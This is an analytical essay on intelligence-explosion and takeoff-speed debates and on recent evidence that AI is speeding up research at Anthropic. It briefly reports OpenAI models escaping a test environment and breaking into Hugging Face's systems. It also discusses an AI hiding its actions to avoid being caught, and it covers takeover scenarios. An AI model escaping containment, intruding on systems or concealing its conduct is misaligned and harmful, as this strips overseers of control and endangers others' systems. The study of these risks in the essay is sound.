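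Yudkowsky argued that scientific progress sped up because each discovery opened the way to others, while the human brain hardly changed. Evolution had produced brains that could do science, but scientists couldn't redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own design wouldn't have this limit. He expected one of two results. If the AI was too weak to improve itself much, very little would happen, but above some threshold it would go "FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement.

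He described several ways an AI might cross the threshold suddenly. It might rent or steal a huge amount of computing power, and every later improvement to its code would then run on all of that hardware. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but an AI that succeeded in this might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. The AI might also come to understand AI theory as well as its makers do. A week is also a longer time for a machine than for us, since a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week.

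Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool. Its tools are good for improving each other, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them in 1968 along with video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

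Hanson also relied on the history of economic growth. In his view, only three developments had sharply raised the growth rate since our species appeared: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry didn't leave one winner in control of everything, because knowledge spread and others copied it. Hanson expected the next jump to follow the same pattern, with the world economy doubling every week to every month and a great many people and machines taking part. He put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

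An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so it is odd to call Hanson a gradualist. He expected change much faster than most economists would consider. He found it hardest to believe that one AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, before any other team could react.

The two men nearly agreed on what would decide the matter. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added another factor, how directly a competitor's output improves its own ability. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. So a lot depends on whether building a powerful AI takes a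 few deep ideas or thousands of small ones.

### What each man made of the other's evidence

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own concepts and applied them to the distant future, where nobody could check them, without first testing them on familiar things. When Hanson tried such a test, Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict that the arrival of human culture raised growth far more than farming or industry did. As far as Hanson could tell, the three increases were about the same size.

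Yudkowsky answered that economists had tested their models only on human beings. Hanson's future contained machines that were like people but cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky thought it left out the most important thing, which was that someone could enlarge or redesign the machines. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas shown to work before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

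That concession means the growth record can't rule out a sharp break. But it doesn't make a break likely, and it is even weaker evidence that a single project would keep the gains. Yudkowsky's argument for that outcome requires abilities to double so quickly that no rival can copy the crucial idea in time. He offered no equation for this and said that real progress would have too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to predict the curve. I. J. Good's argument also leaves open whether one project would keep the gains, since an intelligence explosion could happen in one machine or in ten thousand.

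In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that superintelligence will come at all, but he sides with Hanson if it does. He points out that people with high IQs don't get smarter over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. This is weak evidence about machines, because Yudkowsky's argument is about minds that can edit themselves, copy themselves and run on more hardware, and people can't do any of these things.

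### Does a weaker version always come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the gradualist view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow by an average of 19 per cent a year. Growth of 5, 12, 22 and 40 per cent in successive years would just be enough. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the most dramatic economic change in history. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

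His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. People would therefore see AI transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on the essay followed by a conversation, Yudkowsky accepts that there is always some earlier version but denies that it must have a similar effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but it was useless as a power source. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught, while one that could hide everything might act.

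Yudkowsky's best example of a sudden gain in ability is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that technology was a side effect. AI companies do try to make their machines useful, he argued, so an AI that falls just short of human ability should be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small number of genetic changes had still turned an ape's brain into one that could work out nuclear physics, so a small change in design can sometimes bring a huge gain in ability.

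I think Christiano has the stronger argument about products. A company with a machine that does most of an engineer's job will sell it rather than wait for a perfect one. But Yudkowsky's reply shows that the last improvement could matter much more than the earlier ones, and a smooth history of sales doesn't rule that out.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then discussed the game of Go. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016, as a break in the trend. By Christiano's figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. After allowing for better hardware and other distortions, Christiano still put AlphaZero roughly ten years ahead of the trend.

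He didn't think this was much evidence about AI in general, because few people had been working on Go before DeepMind spent heavily on it. He expected big jumps in small, neglected fields and steadier progress in large industries, where thousands of people have already taken the obvious steps. He saw nuclear weapons as about the most sudden development one could plausibly expect, and even those took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought a machine that improves itself would be more like an invention than an industry. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until such a machine bypassed the economy.

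Christiano complained that this view allows almost anything to happen until the end. Normal growth in output is what Yudkowsky expected, and if a weaker AI makes a lot of money, he can say it wasn't the kind that matters. The complaint is fair. A forecast of an event that gives no early signs can still be right, but other people have little reason to trust it.

### Aaronson's ants and frogs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky about when the change would come. In their 2009 dialogue, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Aaronson granted that machines could build smarter machines until they reached the physical limits of intelligence, and he knew of nothing in physics that ruled this out. Yudkowsky expected it within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, while Aaronson guessed it would take a few thousand years.

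Aaronson based his estimate of "a few thousand years" on how hard the problem had turned out to be. In the 1960s researchers had thought of computer vision as a summer project for a student, and fifty years later they were still working on it. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky pointed out that if you have no idea of the scale, a natural guess is that a project will take about as long again as it has taken so far. Since AI research began in the 1950s, that gave another 50 or 60 years. He suggested that Aaronson's estimate was just a way of saying that the problem felt extremely hard, and Aaronson said this was basically correct.

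Aaronson also expected plenty of warning. He thought new technology usually comes from many people around the world and seldom from a small group working in secret, with the Manhattan Project a rare exception. He expected people to see "ant-level" AI, then "frog-level" AI, then a series of further steps. Yudkowsky said AI had already passed the ant level and was moving toward the frog level. Aaronson wondered how anyone could judge this.

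His question shows a weakness in his own forecast. A program can do many things an ant can't and still fail at things every ant does. If two experts can't agree on whether a step has already happened, that step won't work very well as a warning.

### How the forecasts have held up

In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, Aaronson admitted that he had been wrong about the timing. He wrote that he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and had let his ignorance become a guess that everything would stay much the same. In his defence, he noted that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, whereas the progress came from making neural networks larger. Aaronson's expectation that there would be warning held up better, because the public could use a long series of weaker models before the current ones, though none of them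 was much like an ant or a frog.

Yudkowsky was much closer on timing, but the way AI developed counts against his picture of takeoff. In 2008 he described programmers who only partly understand intelligence pushing a machine fairly smoothly up to average human ability, with the machine doing little to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. It is close to what happened. He more firmly ruled out people pushing a machine past the level of a very smart human and the machine continuing to improve smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. AI now makes discoveries in mathematics that specialists had missed for decades, so this second prediction is being tested.

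Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, and they haven't. He also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it hopeless. Engineers got much further by letting neural networks learn from text. Still, Hanson concluded from Cyc that machines learned slowly because they knew so little, and that idea looks better now than the project does. So far he has also been right that no small team would leave the rest behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build models of broadly similar ability.

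Christiano's record is mixed. AI did become a large industry that improves as companies spend more, and flawed models turned out to be useful, though in 2021 Yudkowsky had compared GPT-3, an early language model, to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations and is therefore almost worthless. But world output hasn't come near to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in the next two or three years, there would be no time for such a doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition.

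The two men did record one forecast that could be tested. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. If we take the figures as 8 and 16 per cent, someone who trusted both men equally before the result should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much.

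Christiano thought such a large shift would be unreasonable, because neither of them had considered the question carefully. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 per cent, and in 2025 neither model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The medal shows that Christiano was too cautious about mathematics, but it is only slight evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden.

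### Three hard cases

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually and still have a sudden effect on the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.1 per cent of world output and the amount it produces triples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is about 3 per cent in the first year and only 8 per cent in the fourth. It then rises to 16, 37 and 78 per cent over the next three years, and in the eighth year output more than doubles. If AI's output grew fast enough, the economy could double in one year without first completing a doubling over four years, even if AI's abilities had never jumped suddenly.

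In this example, people have about eight years to act if they watch the machines, but perhaps three if they wait for the economic statistics. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains another advantage of gradual improvement. Researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and this works better if the next one is only a little more capable. It could help even if the whole takeoff is short.

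But people may not use the extra time that a gradual change would give them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a sudden danger with a clear threshold, such as switching on a new particle collider, makes people stop and check. When a danger grows slowly, researchers may take each small step without examining where the steps lead. The argument is based on very few examples, but it is a good reason not to assume that a slow change would be safe.

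The reverse case is a sudden gain in ability that people are slow to adopt. The matrix multiplication method that OpenAI's AI found in autumn 2026 went far beyond what specialists had managed in decades, but it has made no ordinary program faster. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, but testing and approval take far longer, so designing one in an hour would change almost nothing. Where a new ability has to pass through factories, regulators and customers, people have years to correct mistakes.

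People have much less time to respond if an AI system's owner can use its abilities privately. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or any customers to use a better model for its own research. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does not protect against the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion depends on, and it may lead outsiders to underestimate how much is happening.

Hanson's future is the third case, with very fast change spread over many companies. No single project can control the rest, and a company whose AI misbehaves has rivals with the means to resist it. Hanson also thought that machines would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to preserve these while getting rid of humans. Yudkowsky thought that machines with no built-in concern for people would find it easy to agree to exclude humans.

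Whoever is right about that, the spread makes some mistakes harder to correct. A single project's staff can stop work on a dangerous design, but if a thousand companies have it, all of them have to stop, and any that stops first falls behind the rest. At Hanson's slowest rate, the economy would grow to 64 times its size during six months of treaty negotiations.

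## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI can do much of a company's research without speeding up the company's progress. If programming wasn't what slowed researchers down, they can hand most of it to AI and still take as long as before to produce a better model. So the claim that AI is speeding up its own development also needs evidence that models are improving faster and that AI is the reason. An intelligence explosion further requires that each speed-up help cause the next.

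### Research that machines already do

There is good evidence that AI does research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how people first copied short pieces of code from chatbots and later used agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents can now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic doesn't date, agents would build and train new models themselves.

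In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

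Evidence about AI models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes worse results on broader tasks that METR set later. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's and METR's results are compatible, because choosing the next step in somebody else's project is easier than thinking of a project worth doing.

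### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving the same tasks to skilled people and to the model. A horizon of 27 hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, not that the model works for 27 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this. 53AI, which reprinted Anthropic's essay, quotes METR's earlier finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the old tasks could measure.

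| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

At the latest rate, the horizon would reach a working month in nine or ten months and a working year in a little under two years.

This measure gives little sign of a new acceleration during 2026, although the table seems to show progress getting steadily faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's previous update, had already put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It put growth before 2024 at about three times a year, so much of the acceleration probably came before agents could do much research.

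The essay connects the faster pace with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for this can use ten times as much without buying many more chips, but one that already uses half can't, so the essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November, but the argument shows how a company could speed up progress by moving chips between uses, even if AI did none of the research.

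The tasks also mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph also doesn't measure how fast research goes. A model might be able to do a month's programming and then have to wait weeks for the chips to test the code.

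### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that research is going faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

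METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous and relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. News reports dropped some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a claim about everything the systems can do.

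The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Models and assumptions | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the top row is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

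A single jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 14. The index rises by 29 points that year, almost double the usual amount, but by only 15 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump when Mythos arrived. But METR also had scores for newer unreleased models, and he argues that these rule out a jump with no change in the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. So a single jump probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, but the acceleration may be smaller than METR's headline figure.

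METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR may therefore have better reasons for its conclusion than it could publish. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might disagree. Bot Mutiny reports two further reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

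The public evidence alone makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up. It doesn't establish that it has doubled.

### An earlier speed-up, and the scale

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research at the time, so even if progress nearly doubles in pace, that is not enough to show that AI is improving itself.

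METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of that earlier speed-up, and the new one comes on top of it. The index for the whole industry also shows some recent acceleration, although less than Anthropic's own. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later. That gain of 20 points in a year is roughly 1.4 times the trend of about 14. Two models are limited evidence, but the result is close to METR's figure for all developers.

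In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use in these fields because computers can check the answers. Progress in fields without such checks may not have sped up as much.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so models can gain points faster without improving any faster. This matters for METR's result because its range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from changing an assumption about task difficulty, and that assumption affects how far apart the points are. METR also noted that the best models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so these benchmarks can't distinguish them well.

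### People, money and computing power

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

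A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger gain for researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If computing power still supplies one, software has to supply three for the total to double from two to four.

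But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. In her picture, it is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes.

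Her figure is close to estimates from Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

An experiment would be better, but METR has had trouble running one. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more software developers were refusing to take part in its study because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI probably refuse most often, which would make the results understate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more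 than in early 2025, but the data were very weak evidence of how much more.

Cotra's estimate assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. If Anthropic also tripled its experiments, tripling the labour would be enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks something like this happened, since a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

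labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour and research computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the proportional gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80 per cent gives AI a 44 per cent share. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff forecast came up earlier, says by contrast in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that labour growth has accelerated and computing growth has not. METR's finding about computing power for training doesn't settle the disagreement, because Tadepalli is concerned with the chips that run experiments. Anthropic could settle it by publishing how much computing power its researchers used each quarter.

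Anthropic has had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown three- or fourfold. A company with more money can hire more people and run more experiments, so its models may improve faster even if AI does none of the research. This is still a feedback loop, because the money comes from selling AI, but it is the slower economic one.

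### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

His reason is that the feedback loop has three stages, and the assessment provides much more evidence about one of them than about the others. Better models have increased the amount of useful research labour faster than he expected. The extra labour has also sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strongest bottleneck theories, though a shortage could still appear later. He has learned only a little about how much further improvement each increase in research effort brings. Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, he expects full automation to double or triple the speed of progress,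 which he thinks would already be more than people can handle.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is one of the most important parts of the assessment for predicting an intelligence explosion.

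The staff polls give a rough measure of how strongly AI is speeding up its own development. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, the median had tripled to 12 times. AECI would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months, at the rate of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's graph. This implies that research labour grew by about 7 per cent for each point, less than half the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated is needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

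This is weak evidence, because different people answered the two polls, in different ways, and the earlier criticisms of staff surveys apply to both. But it does show that AI could make researchers 12 times faster while the feedback loop is still too weak to keep accelerating without more people and chips.

Cotra considers the opposite case, in which faster research soon produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she also points out that ideas run out faster when research goes faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Twelve months at double speed can't show whether AI's help is growing fast enough to speed progress up further.

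### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 considers the threshold met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave this estimate with less certainty and said the speed-up had plausibly passed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

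On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, writing four days earlier, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation, which is sensible for a warning meant to come early. But the announcement is a forecast by people with a lot of private information and shouldn't count as another measurement alongside METR's. No measurement could have settled the matter. A threshold of exactly 2 falls well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the comparison under the policy is with the fastest earlier rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later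 increase look larger than it was.

The next year's data may also be harder to interpret. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If Anthropic's scores now rise more slowly, the delay could be the reason.

### The forecasts for 2027

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress a good deal. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers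 in the world and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The change was mainly due to METR's assessment. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has raised the pace by about 0.7 times its earlier level (0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues also use a speed-up of 1.7 times, which they say is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

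With METR's figure for all developers and a share of 50 per cent for AI, which is more than Tadepalli allows, the speed-up is only 1.2 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The starting figure matters a lot for a forecast. In August the group extrapolated AI's help to programmers by assuming that the amount above 1 keeps doubling. If the speed-up of research as a whole grows in the same way, a forecast that starts from 1.2 reaches any later level nearly two doublings after one that starts from 1.7.

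The forecasters know the field well, and they changed their minds quickly when they saw strong evidence. But their new dates follow largely from METR's estimate, so the forecasts don't independently confirm it.

### Altman and the Sydney reply

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that he had been waiting for this his whole life. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Riemer and Peter replied that he was wrong. Their employer, the University of Sydney, also published the reply as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026).

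Riemer and Peter say "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge. It is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and begins to improve itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. This definition combines an intelligence explosion with Vinge's horizon. Altman was talking about one long exponential, which is accelerating change. He could be right that technology is advancing ever faster even if they are right that no intelligence explosion has begun. Still, Riemer and Peter had good reason to object, because most people who hear that we are in the singularity will think of something more dramatic than a continuing trend.

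Riemer and Peter mainly argue that today's models can't make themselves smarter. Once a company has trained a model, its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, stay fixed. A few days before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were exactly the same afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy.

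METR's findings don't contradict any of this. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require a model that learns as it runs. In Good's argument, each machine designs the next, and a model with fixed weights can write code and produce training data for its successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models do some of this work, but reply that people still start every round. That matters for control, because those people can also decide not to start one. It matters less for speed, because if someone pressed a button once a month and machines did everything else, each generation could still arrive sooner than the last.

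Riemer and Peter also argue that human and machine intelligence can't be measured on the same scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI has passed the human level in general. But the feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research, even if it is bad at other things. Riemer and Peter also say that models lack goals of their own, but the loop doesn't require such goals, because a company can tell its models to work on the next one.

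METR's later assessment weakens the reply in one respect. It makes it much harder to believe that AI is only a minor convenience in building new models, as someone still could in July. But METR's findings still support Riemer and Peter on whether AI can do the job alone. As of October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although some of Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

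## The comparison with a bomb, good or bad

People still choose how to build each new AI model. To anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, this suggests trying to make the first advanced AI a good bomb rather than a bad bomb before the explosion starts. Either would set off a rise in machine intelligence that nobody could stop, but a good bomb would lead to cures and discoveries, while a bad one would kill people or take away their control over the future.

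*Shaping the intelligence explosion* (Wood, 2009) reports on a 2009 talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the talk, she compared intelligence to a lever long enough to move the world. A smarter agent can find more ways to reach its goal, so its goal matters a great deal.

The comparison with a bomb assumes that nobody can stop the explosion once it has begun, that the machine's character doesn't change afterwards, and that its makers can choose that character. Any of these could be false while the others are true. A machine that nobody can stop might still change its goals, and then its makers' choice would matter little. It might also keep the same goals forever without anyone having chosen them. The word "first" adds the assumption that the first such machine could keep later ones from undoing its work.

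### Other versions of the image

I. J. Good asked less of the makers. They only had to make the machine docile enough to tell them how to control it. But they would be relying on its advice before they knew whether it was docile.

Good later became much gloomier. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a biographical note from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

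Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", a line that Khatchadourian (2015) brought to New Yorker readers in *The Doomsday Invention*. *Book review*, by Chace, quotes the longer passage, which says that the sensible thing would be to put the bomb down and find an adult. Bostrom thinks there is almost no chance that all the children will do so, and there is no adult. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group post, summarizes his last chapter and describes a large group of children holding the triggers. Having one careful AI developer is much less reassuring when there are many others. If each of 20 children has an independent 2 per cent chance of setting the bomb off, the chance that at least one will is 33 per cent.

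Bostrom has since compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). Unlike someone who leaves a bomb alone, a patient who refuses the surgery still dies. Suppose someone has 40 years left and would live for 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Counting only expected years of life, that person should accept up to a 96 per cent chance of immediate death. The paper also uses more careful models, but they too cover only people who already exist, and someone who cares about future generations has much more to lose. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, points out that Bostrom still thinks the risk of extinction is substantial.

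In Chalmers's version, the makers deliberately build a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main aim is to destroy the planet or some population. Its second aim is to create ever more intelligent machines with the same aims until they succeed. Because these makers want the AI to have destructive goals, better methods for giving an AI its goals would help them too. Chalmers also doubts that well-meaning makers will be able to impose the constraints they want, because financial, intellectual or military competition may push them to leave those constraints out.

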